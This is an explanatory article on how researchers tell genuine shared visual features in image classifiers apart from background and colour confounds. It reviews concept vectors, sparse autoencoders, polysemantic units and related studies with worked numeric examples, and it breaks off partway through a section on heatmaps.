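# Separating shared visual features from background and colour confounds in image classifiers

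## What it means for image classes to share a feature

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "tiger shark", "airliner" or "strawberry". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. The network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers for each picture, and researchers study them to find out how it arrives at its answers. Some of these numbers rise for pictures of a single class, while others rise for several classes, which suggests but does not prove that those classes have something visible in common.

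Suppose one of the numbers a classifier computes from an image is high for photographs of tiger sharks and airliners, and low for almost everything else. Both have roughly the same shape, a long tapered body with fins, if an airliner's wings and tail count as fins. But people photograph sharks under water and airliners in the sky, so most pictures of either also contain a lot of blue. The number could be high because of the body shape or because of the blue background. Collecting more photographs of the same kind won't help much in finding out which, because nearly all of them will contain both.

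### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel (its red, green and blue). The simplest classifier multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results, using a different set of weights for each class. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a lecture from a university course on computer vision, works this through for a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with a constant of 1.1 added at the end:

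0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so the classifier's answer is "dog". A formula called the softmax then turns such scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the correct class gets a higher probability. The label is the only guidance, so the program is never told that a shark has fins or that water is not part of a shark.

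A neural network puts many layers of such sums between the pixels and the class scores. Each sum weights numbers from the layer below and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A *unit* is a neuron or filter that computes one of these sums. In the networks most common in this research, each unit computes a number at every position in the image. Its *activation* is the number it gives for an image or for a region of one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the classifier InceptionV1 and found, in its early layers, units that respond to edges and curves. Later layers combined these into units that respond to wheels and dog heads.

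Some units in trained networks respond across classes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and hangars. The network had never been given the label "airplane", but one of its units, number 150, responded to airplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, by counting an image as showing an aircraft if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the airliner and warplane classes from all the others with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is high for one unit, but it doesn't show how much of the success comes from the shape of the aircraft and how much from sky and runways. Bau and colleagues needed other evidence for that, including where in the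 picture the unit was active.

### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

In this field, a *concept* is a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "wheel", that a classifier's internal activity may represent. The representation may be spread across several units. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Images of striped things may lie further along some slanted direction in that space than other images do, and this direction is called a *concept vector*.

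*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for finding a concept vector. To get a vector for "striped", a researcher gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records one layer's activations. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Thirty example images can be enough. The activation of the vector for a new image is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector.

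The method always produces a vector, but the vector may not closely match the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues made one for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three top-ranked pictures were all pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs showed suits and ties.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without anyone naming a concept first. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

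activations ≈ a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + …

The dictionary has many more entries than the layer has units, and a penalty during training keeps most of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on at zero for any one image. *ESSI* (2026) explains that the method was developed because single units are often hard to interpret. A *polysemantic unit*, for example, responds to several unrelated properties. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

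### Shared features, confounds and other rivals

A *shared feature* is a property of the objects in two or more classes that triggers the same unit or concept vector in each. If the unit in the opening case responds to the fins on both the shark and the airliner, fins are a shared feature. A *confound* is a property that accompanies the supposed shared feature in the images and could explain the response instead, as the blue could here. Which properties count as confounds depends on the claim being tested, and some cases are open to dispute.

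Looking at the pictures that excite a unit is a weak way to decide whether image classes share a feature. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports a unit that fires for animals and cars. Its author guesses that round, eye-like shapes are the common element, but calls this reading subjective. Olah and colleagues found a similar unit that fires for cats and cars, and generated synthetic images to excite it as strongly as possible. The images showed cat eyes, whiskers and furry legs, as well as shiny car fronts. They concluded that the cats and cars had no subtle property in common, although headlights that look like eyes would be a plausible explanation for this unit too.

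A better way is to change one thing and see whether the activation moves. A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image in which one property is changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. To make one, researchers often start from a *mask*, a map marking which pixels belong to the object. A *background swap* keeps those pixels and replaces the rest. For colour there is also the option of *colour-matched images*, which have the same distribution of colours but differ in whether the supposed feature is present. The rival explanations of the shark and airliner unit predict different results:

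| Explanation | In this case | Background replaced, object kept | Colours changed, shapes kept | Object replaced, background kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object part | Tapered body with fins | Stays high | Stays high | Falls, unless the new object has fins |
| Pose | Long object seen from the side | Stays high | Stays high | Falls, unless the new object lies the same way |
| Scene | Open water or open sky | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
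| Colour | Large area of blue | Falls, unless the new background is blue | Falls | Stays high |
| Co-occurring object | A photo agency's watermark | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Several meanings | Fins on sharks, blue around airliners | Stays high for sharks, falls for airliners | Stays high for sharks, falls for airliners | Falls for sharks, stays high for airliners |

Some rows differ only slightly, and separating them takes a narrower change to the image. Turning the shark to face the camera separates the effect of pose from that of fins, and erasing only the watermark separates its effect from that of the scene. A polysemantic unit can also look exactly like a detector of a shared part. If a unit responds to a shark's gills and, separately, to jet engines, it will keep responding through every background swap in both classes, and only changes to individual parts would reveal that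 it responds to two different features.

A real unit can respond strongly to both the object and the background, so researchers measure how much its activation changes as well as whether it changes. The *object effect* is the average change in activation when only the object changes, and the *background effect* is the average change when only the background changes.

For the colour row, *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that detects red objects and is active for strawberries. Unripe strawberries and strawberries in greyscale photographs do not activate the unit, and GoogLeNet often misclassifies those pictures.

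### Why the training images cannot settle the question

Suppose every training image of a shark or an airliner contained blue, and no other training image did. A network that used blue to separate these two classes from the rest would do as well in training as one that used fins, because training rewards correct labels and both networks would assign the same ones.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this situation using training sets of simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape and size each predicted the class perfectly. In their illustration, small objects belong to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. The network is shown a small blue triangle only after training, and its answer indicates whether it learned to use size (class 1), shape (class 2) or colour (class 3).

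The networks relied mostly on colour. On images that broke the pairing, networks of three quite different designs labelled by colour with near 100% accuracy. For two of the designs, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance level for three classes. The ranking of the cues hardly changed over ten runs from different random starting weights. Scimeca and colleagues argue that cues with a short description, such as colour, correspond to a far larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to arrive at one of those settings. This gives good reason to suspect, even before testing, that the shark and airliner unit responds to blue.

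Ordinary photographs are less tidy than this. Some show sharks on fishing boats or airliners in hangars, and these exceptions push training away from the background, though how strongly is uncertain. In this literature, *spurious* features are those that correlate with the label but don't define the class. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work in which standard classifiers fit spurious features even when those features predict the label less reliably than the real feature does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states that a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the real one, and tends to ignore the real one early in training.

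The fewer examples a class has, the more likely they are to share an irrelevant property by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) includes a calculation of this chance. If each image has an irrelevant yes-or-no property with probability one half, the probability that all *n* examples of a class agree on it is 2^(1−n). With ten examples, that is 1 in 512. But a photograph has many properties, and among 10,000 independent ones, about 20 would match across all ten examples by chance. Images from outside the class can rule out some of these properties, but only if they happen to show them.

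Measuring how strongly each property is associated with the label does not help either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured this on RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, and found that surface visual features carried about as much information about the label as the expressions did. The evidence has to come from images in which the properties do not appear together.

### Brown or furry: the problem in research on visual attributes

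Researchers ran into this problem before they were reading concepts out of deep networks. Around 2010, many computer vision researchers studied *visual attributes*, properties such as "furry", "metallic" or "has wheels" that people can name and that many kinds of object share. They hoped a program could learn "furry" from rabbits, dogs and bears, and then recognise it on an animal it had never seen. They usually trained a separate detector for each attribute on labelled images.

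Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, argued that attribute detectors often learn a correlated property instead of the intended one. If the furry animals in the training images are mostly brown, a detector for "furry" may become a detector for "brown", or for a blend of the two. Attributes are especially prone to this because the same patch of an object can be brown, round and shiny, so even marking the right region would not separate them.

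Their remedy was to train all the detectors together and use what people already know about which attributes belong together. They sorted the attributes into groups such as colour, texture and shape, mostly taking over groupings that came with the datasets. Each image was a list of measurements, with colour and texture, and different parts of the picture, in separate places on the list. Training then minimised the detectors' errors plus a penalty:

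errors + λ × (sum, over every measurement and every group, of √(w₁² + w₂² + …))

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights that the attributes in one group give to one measurement, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two attributes each give a measurement a weight of 1, the penalty is √2, about 1.41, when they belong to the same group and 1 + 1 = 2 when they belong to different groups. The penalty is therefore smaller when "brown" and "red" rely on the same colour measurement than when "brown" and "furry" do. Jayaraman and colleagues describe this as sharing within groups and competition between them. A detector can still use another group's measurement if that reduces its errors enough.

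They tested the method on birds, mammals, and a mixed set of everyday objects and animals. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks images with the attribute above images without it. Each cell gives the score for the ordinary separate detectors first and the score for the new method second.

| Test images | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA) | Mixed objects (aPY-25) |
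| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classes absent from training | 0.184 → 0.211 | 0.537 → 0.550 | 0.273 → 0.299 |
| Untypical members of training classes | 0.271 → 0.296 | no data | 0.285 → 0.332 |
| All members of training classes | 0.237 → 0.265 | 0.669 → 0.648 | 0.377 → 0.302 |

The gains on unseen classes are modest but appear in all three datasets. The bottom row is at least as informative. On two of the datasets, the new method did worse on new pictures of familiar classes, where the old correlations still held and could help a detector, and better on exceptions such as albino elephants. We would expect this pattern if the ordinary detectors relied on correlated properties. Jayaraman and colleagues call the losses mild, though the loss on the mixed objects is a fifth of the score.

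How the attributes were grouped seems to have mattered. Treating all attributes as one group, or each as a group of its own, gave 0.178 on the unseen birds, slightly worse than separate training. The method also did better than an earlier one that looked for "wheel" by comparing cars with and without wheels, doing the same for buses, and pooling the results. The earlier method fails if the cars with wheels are also always the metallic ones.

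When a classifier had to recognise ten classes of animal from descriptions, with no training pictures of them, better attributes raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 30.6%. On the mixed objects, accuracy fell from 20.1% to 19.4%.

This remedy would only partly fix the shark and airliner unit. Competition works only between attributes that somebody has listed, and "blue water behind the object" may not be on the list. The remedy also relied on hand-designed measurements that already separated colour from texture. A deep network learns its own measurements, and can mix colour and shape in the same unit.

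*Divide, Share, and Conquer*, a later chapter by the same group (Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues), raised a different doubt, which was whether an attribute is a single visual property. A fluffy dog and a fluffy towel don't look alike, although the same word describes both. A shark's fin and an airliner's tail may not share a visual property either, and a classifier could recognise both classes correctly without representing anything they have in common.

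### Reading a concept as an explanation

People look for concepts inside classifiers mainly to explain decisions, for example that a classifier answered "airliner" because it detected wings and a tail. Someone who believes that explanation will expect the classifier to recognise an airliner parked in a hangar. If the unit thought to detect wings and a tail was responding to blue sky instead, the explanation fails when the sky is missing, which is when someone might want to rely on it.

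Good accuracy on ordinary test images is poor evidence that a concept vector tracks the concept it is named after. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary vector for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second vector, using those images in place of the horse images. Across 148 concepts, the second vectors distinguished images with the concept from images without it 74% of the time, despite being trained on no examples of the concept. The ordinary vectors scored 81%, and guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that people who choose a vector's name beforehand are prone to confirmation bias and seldom examine the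 result as closely as they would an unnamed direction.

Even when a unit is correctly named after a concept, the classifier may not use that concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that matching a unit with a human concept does not show that removing the unit would change any prediction. Researchers check this by *ablation*, which means removing a unit's or concept vector's contribution and measuring how the output changes. A confound that the classifier relies on for its predictions is called a *shortcut*. A unit might respond to blue while the classifier hardly depends on that unit, in which case the classifier may still recognise airliners in hangars. Or the unit might respond to real fins while the prediction "airliner" comes mostly from other units that respond to the sky.

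## Finding a concept that several classes appear to share

A layer of a classifier can have hundreds or thousands of units, so the first step is to find the few that respond to all the classes of interest and to little else. One can score each unit against a chosen group of classes, or train a sparse autoencoder and check which classes activate each of its directions. Both methods only produce candidates, because they can pick out a shared background such as blue sky as easily as a shared object part such as a fin.

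### Scoring units against a group of classes

Alsallakh and colleagues, in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for units in GoogLeNet that respond to whole groups of ImageNet classes, such as wheeled vehicles. They took the groups from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning and supplies ImageNet's class names. For each image, they added up a unit's activations at all positions to get a single response. They then scored the unit's relevance to a group:

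relevance = (lower quartile of the responses to images in the group) ÷ (upper quartile of the responses to all other images)

A quarter of the responses lie below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper quartile. Relevance is therefore high when a unit responds strongly to at least three quarters of the group and weakly to at least three quarters of everything else. The table shows invented responses for two units. When five numbers are sorted in ascending order, the lower quartile is the second and the upper quartile is the fourth.

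| Unit | Responses to five vehicles | Responses to five other images | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4, 8, 9, 11, 14 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 15 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 20, 25, 30 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

Unit B has the higher average response to vehicles (15.6 against 9.2), but it does not respond to two of the five, and its relevance is low. Unit A responds to nearly all of them. Unit A's highest response, 15, was to an image outside the group, but this did not affect its relevance score. Up to a quarter of the outside images can produce responses that high without affecting the score, so a unit can be highly relevant to vehicles and respond just as strongly to some other, smaller group.

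Alsallakh and colleagues found that some of the units that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, and concluded that these units detect poses common to both. This is plausible, since a car and a cow seen from the side both have a long body held up at each end. But cars and cows also both stand on the ground, usually outdoors, and the relevance score would be the same if the units responded to this setting instead.

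More generally, they found that the features shared by a group are often based on shape, pose and background. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, while background helped distinguish fishes and geological formations. Colour and some textures tended to be shared by classes scattered across the hierarchy. For devices, they found no unit that responded clearly more to the group than to other images. Results also depended on layer depth, as no unit in an early layer responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but units in a later layer did. They chose the labels "shape", "pose" and "background" by looking at images that activated the units and at maps of the pixels responsible. Their separate experiment with greyscale images tested only the role of colour.

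Sharks and airliners are not a group in WordNet, but the formula works for any set of classes. However, pooling their images can hide missing responses to one class. If there are equal numbers of each and the unit responds to every shark, the lower quartile can stay above zero even when almost half of the airliners produce no response. It is safer to calculate the lower quartile for each class separately and use the smaller value.

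Adding up activations over all positions also favours backgrounds. A unit that gives 0.5 at each of 40 positions in the sky has a total response of 20, and so does a unit that gives 10 at each of two positions on a fin. Sky usually covers more of the image than fins do, so even a weak response to it can produce high relevance. Using the highest activation in the image instead of the sum would reduce this problem, but the score would then depend on a single position.

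### Searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

Researchers have increasingly turned to directions in the activations because single units are often polysemantic, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems. To look for a shared feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a researcher can average each direction's activation over the images of each class and list the directions whose average is high for both classes.

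Some of these directions seem to match parts of objects. Sharma (*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a classifier of aircraft types and found several directions that correspond to recognisable aircraft structures. Other directions were polysemantic, and the method located features only coarsely within the image. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the scores used to monitor a sparse autoencoder's training do not directly show whether its directions match meaningful concepts, so an autoencoder can reproduce a layer's activations well without having a direction that a person would call "fin".

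Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, went a step further and sorted the directions by their role in each class. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, using the photographs in ImageNet. For any class, their method puts each concept in one of these categories:

- A *target* concept is essential to recognising the class and distinctive of it, such as a sea turtle's shell.
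- A *context* concept appears in images of the class but is not needed to recognise it, such as a beach or open water.
- A *bias* concept is a context concept that appears with the class disproportionately often. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15% are under water, so for that class the beach is a bias concept.

To separate target from context, the method uses the places where a concept is active as a rough mask. It measures how well CLIP matches the image to the name of the class, first for the whole image, then with the concept's region hidden, and finally with everything else hidden:

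necessity = match for the whole image ÷ match with the region hidden

sufficiency = match with only the region visible ÷ match for the whole image

It averages each ratio over the images of the class, and the concept's alignment score is the mean of the two averages. For example, suppose a turtle photograph has a match of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 when the shell is hidden and to 0.27 when only the shell is visible. Necessity is 1.5, sufficiency is 0.9 and the score is 1.2. If the match is 0.29 with the sand hidden and 0.18 with only the sand visible, the ratios for sand are 1.03 and 0.6, and its score is 0.82. A concept counts as a target if its score is far enough above the average for that class. Among the remaining concepts, those whose average activation is at least one standard deviation above the mean count as biases.

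On ImageNet and two other collections, the method found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. Some were odd, such as necklaces for the class "mannequin" and New York City for "ice skating rink". Choi and Lim also tested the method on datasets in which each class was paired with a known background or other irrelevant property. On the hardest of these, NICO++, they took the ten images in which a suspected bias was most active and checked how many contained the paired property. The share was 73 to 74%, compared with 60 to 67% for the best earlier method. On an easier dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, their method and two earlier ones all scored 100%.

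For the shark and airliner problem, a direction that is a target concept in both classes may be a shared feature, and one that is a context concept in both may be a confound. This sorting is useful, but it relies on CLIP to identify what is essential. If CLIP partly recognises sharks by the water around them, hiding the water will lower the match, and "blue water" may count as a target. The masks are also coarse. They divide the whole image into a 16 by 16 grid, so a fin may fill only a few squares, and the method locates small objects less well than large regions such as lakes.

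The sorting also describes the photographs and CLIP rather than the classifier being studied. However, Choi and Lim compared their categories with the behaviour of 34 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest on images where the target and bias concepts were both strong, and lowest where both were weak. The classifiers did better with a strong target and a weak bias than with the reverse. This suggests that the target concepts mattered more to these classifiers than the biases did, though the photographs in each category may also differ in other ways.

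### Comparing whole classes

If two classes share a great deal, the directions that represent them should be similar. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Interpretability* on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. For each class they computed a *steering direction*, meant to push a network's answer towards that class when added to an image's activations. They did this by averaging the sparse-autoencoder activations of the ten images in that class that CLIP classified most confidently.

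The average cosine similarity between two classes was 0.23, so most pairs had little in common. A few pairs were much more similar: beetle and cockroach (0.91), mouse and shrew (0.89), dolphin and shark (0.84), and snake and worm (0.83). Chatzoudis and colleagues take this as a sign that such classes share visual attributes, which must be right in some sense, but those attributes can include blue water. Four of the ten most similar pairs are animals that people often photograph in or near water: dolphin and shark, dolphin and whale, ray and shark, and otter and seal. Dolphins and sharks do look alike, but we can't tell from the 0.84 how much of their similarity comes from their bodies rather than the water.

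Single directions from the dictionary can be ambiguous in the same way. In photographs of 200 bird species, Chatzoudis and colleagues found a direction that was active for 29 of 30 western gulls, 27 of 30 California gulls and similar shares of several other gull species, and for almost no warblers or hummingbirds. The images that activated it most showed birds that were grey above and white below. But it was also active for 23 of 30 mallards, which fit that description less well and which people usually photograph on water. The photographs' labels describe the birds and not their surroundings, so comparing the direction with the labels could not have shown whether it responded to water.

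Another direction is harder to explain by background. It was active for birds with a white throat and dark eyes, including 60% of ringed kingfishers, 23% of scissor-tailed flycatchers and 13% of Laysan albatrosses. These birds live in quite different places, so a common background is less likely, but the direction misses most of the birds in nearly all of these species.

Work on a different kind of network shows that similarity can have little to do with shared object features. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, without using labels. They described each image by the average activations of the 512 filters in the network's middle layers, then clustered the images with *k-means*, a standard method that repeatedly assigns each image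 to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres and adjusts the centres.

The clusters were well separated, more so than ImageNet's classes in the same activations, and many included images from several classes. One contained athletes and dogs on grass, another various sea creatures against blue, and a third different kinds of round objects. Dogs were grouped by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced. Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the common element as the gist of the scene. They also started k-means from the centres of the labelled classes to make those classes easier to recover, but the algorithm still moved away to similar scene-based clusters.

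The grass shared by the athletes and dogs in the first cluster is easy to recognise as background. If the clusters had contained sharks and airliners, "tapered body" might have seemed a natural label, even if the images had been grouped by background. A denoiser is more likely than a classifier to represent grass because it has to reproduce every pixel, so the result doesn't show that classifiers group images this way. The result is more directly relevant to sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's activations. Chatzoudis and colleagues point out that the directions best suited to reproducing activations can represent background, texture or pose and need not help distinguish classes.

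### One feature, or several in one unit

A candidate may also respond to different things in different classes. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) examined the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that others had retrained to detect objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, they showed a person the ten images that activated the filter most strongly, with the active areas highlighted. The person named a concept if at least seven of the ten highlighted areas showed it.

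For a typical object class, 7% of the filters responded to a part such as a wheel, 3% to a background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. People found no consistent concept for most of the others. The background filters were the most consistent across classes, and a filter for grass usually responded to grass behind any outdoor object. The part filters were less consistent. Some responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles, as a shared feature should, but one responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats.

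Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues thought this filter responded to several things at once, possibly because of a more abstract pattern that people don't notice. Wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of the object and usually touch the ground, so the filter could be responding to the point of contact or to the shadow there. Testing this would require images of wheels off the ground, such as those on an upturned bicycle.

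A common way to check for several meanings is to sort the images that excite a unit into clusters. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this for units in a late layer of the classifier Inception V3:

1. They took the 100 images with the highest activations for the unit and recorded the activations of all 2,048 units in the layer for each image.
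2. They measured the distances between these lists of activations and merged nearby images into clusters until the remaining clusters were further apart than a chosen threshold. This gave the number of clusters.
3. They ran k-means with that number of clusters, and removed outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
4. They averaged the activations in each remaining cluster and scaled the result to a standard length, which gave one concept vector per cluster.

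One unit responded to apples and to sports fields, and the method split it into two vectors, one for each. Three images of nets formed a third cluster, but it was too small to keep. Another unit responded to many kinds of elliptical object, and the method did not split it. When eight people had to pick the odd one out from images for these vectors, they were right every time.

However, the number of clusters depends on the threshold. At one setting, the method split a third unit, which responded to underwater scenes, into two concepts, one covering coral and similar scenes and the other scuba divers. At a higher threshold, it found a single concept. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may blend into each other, in which case whether a unit has one meaning or two is partly a matter of choice.

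A more serious problem for comparing classes is that the method clusters images by everything the layer represents about them, including things that have no effect on the unit in question. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images contained aeroplanes and others boats, which increased the distances between the images even though the planes and boats did not affect the unit's response. Sharks and airliners differ in so many ways that this kind of clustering would probably separate them for any unit, including one that responded to exactly the same shape in both.

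*PURE* avoids this by clustering the causes of the unit's activation. For each image, it works out how much every unit in the layer below contributed:

contribution = activation of the lower unit × change in the upper unit's activation per unit change in the lower one

For example, suppose a unit's activation is 2 times that of lower unit 1 plus 3 times that of lower unit 2, and it ignores lower unit 3, which responds to rippled water. A shark photograph gives the lower units activations of 4, 0 and 9, so their contributions are 8, 0 and 0. The water does not affect the comparison, however active lower unit 3 is. If an airliner photograph gives activations of 0, 3 and 0, the contributions are 0, 9 and 0, so the two classes activate the unit through different lower units. If it gives 5, 0 and 0, the contributions are 10, 0 and 0, so both classes activate the unit through lower unit 1.

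Dreyer and colleagues tested this on three classifiers of the ResNet family, using the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit, cropped to the part that mattered for the activation. Measured by CLIP similarity, their method sorted the crops into more distinct groups than clustering by activations did. One unit they split had responded to both lipstick and boars. For most of this work they fixed the number of clusters at two, and k-means always returns the number it is given, so getting two clusters is not in itself evidence that a unit has two meanings. A common route can also come from a confound. If lower unit 1 responds to blue, the shark and the airliner will have the same route, and the unit above it will look like a detector of a single shared feature.

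### Measuring polysemanticity against chance

Almost any set of images will fall into clusters to some degree, so it helps to know how much clustering to expect by chance. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, built a score around this idea. They cut out the 50 image patches that excite a unit most, describe each patch by its activations in CLIP, and sort the patches into between two and five clusters. They then calculate:

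- how well separated the clusters are, using the *silhouette*, which compares a patch's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one;
- how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images the patches came from;
- how clearly each cluster can be named, which is the gap between the best and second-best matching text in a list of 1,602 phrases.

The method compares each number with a *null*, a set of values obtained from scrambled data. For the class labels, for example, the null comes from shuffling which patch belongs to which cluster. The method calculates how many standard deviations *z* the real value is above the null's average, then converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). The polysemanticity index is the product of the three scores. A unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the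 clusters are two standard deviations above chance on separation, one above on class labels and at chance on names, the index is 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.32.

In the classifier ResNet-50, later layers scored higher than earlier ones. A unit whose patches showed column-like structures in one cluster and foliage in the other scored high, while a unit that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower.

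The calibration, as Gupta and Kumar describe it, has a flaw. They build the null for cluster separation by rotating all the points together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The silhouette depends only on those distances, so its null value should equal its real value. Yet they report that this part of the index separates real units from the null perfectly. They also give two different figures for the whole index, 0.987 in a table and 0.599 in the text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

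Even with a sound null, the index would be risky to use on a candidate shared feature. Patches of shark fins and airliner tails would probably form separate clusters in CLIP, match the class labels closely and have clear, different names. The index would then be high, although the unit might be responding to one shape that occurs in both, because the index measures differences in how CLIP represents the images rather than differences in what the unit responds to.

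Gupta and Kumar also ran a more direct test on ten high-scoring units. They replaced the patch that most excited each unit with another patch and measured the change in activation. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. The drop is surprising because patches from both clusters were among the 50 that most excited the unit, and a unit with two meanings should respond to either. The unit may also respond to the patch's surroundings, in which case pasting in a patch from elsewhere tests the patch and its surroundings together.

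### Why top-activating images are weak evidence

Most of these methods start from the images or patches with the highest activations, which are a very small sample. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a model that can interpret images to judge whether a unit responds to one feature or several. The model's input is the top 20 of 50,000 images, or 0.04%.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how misleading such a sample can be. Judging by the top ten images for each kind of object, people found filters for 59 of the 105 parts marked in the dataset. Only 34 parts passed a stricter test that used every image and counted false alarms, even though this test allowed combinations of filters. When the researchers ignored false alarms, combinations of filters detected more than half of the instances of 71 parts. So the network often responded to the parts, but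 it also responded to many other things that rarely appeared among the top ten images.

Taking more images helps somewhat. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic units, notes that a larger set covers a wider range of activations and may capture more of the concepts that a unit responds to. The results can depend heavily on the number chosen. When Gupta and Kumar ranked units by their index, the ranking based on the top 10 patches had a correlation of only 0.21 with the ranking based on the top 50. Using 40 patches raised the correlation to only 0.42. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top images are informative only for features found in a particular part of the picture, and may fail for features spread across it.

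The images that activate a unit most tend to contain both the shared feature and the confound, which is the main difficulty in separating the two. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 6 when an image contains a fin and by 5 when it contains a lot of blue. Images with both score 11 and fill the top of the list. A shark on the deck of a boat scores 6 and an empty sky scores 5, so neither appears there, although these images would reveal the two separate responses. A person looking at the top 100 would see fins against blue in every one and could attribute the activation to either.

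It is therefore worth sampling each class across the whole range of activations and looking especially for exceptions, such as airliners with low activations and blue scenes without fins. If airliners in hangars score about as high as airliners in the sky, the fin explanation becomes more likely. However, such exceptions differ from typical photographs in lighting and camera angle as well as background.

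## Locating the part of the image that triggers the concept

Photographs of airliners in hangars separate the aircraft from the sky, but they are rare. In ordinary photographs, the positions where a unit is active also provide some evidence of what triggers it. Fins become a more plausible explanation for the shark and airliner unit if it is active over the fins, and a less plausible one if it is active over open water. This check is quick but easy to misread.

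### Comparing a heatmap with a mask

A *heatmap* shows how strong some quantity is at each position of a photograph. The simplest one for a unit comes from its own activations. A late layer of a typical classifier has only about 7 by 7 positions, and software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph, so the heatmap looks more precise than it is. For a concept vector, a researcher can compute the vector's activation at each position and set negative values to zero. The comparison with a mask is then a fraction:

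share inside the mask = activation at positions on the object ÷ activation at all positions

Suppose a unit's activations on a 4 by 4 grid over a shark photograph add up to 20. The shark covers three positions completely, with activations of 6, 4 and 3, and half of a fourth, with an activation of 2. The other 12 positions contribute 5 between them. Half of the fourth position's activation counts as inside:

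(6 + 4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.70

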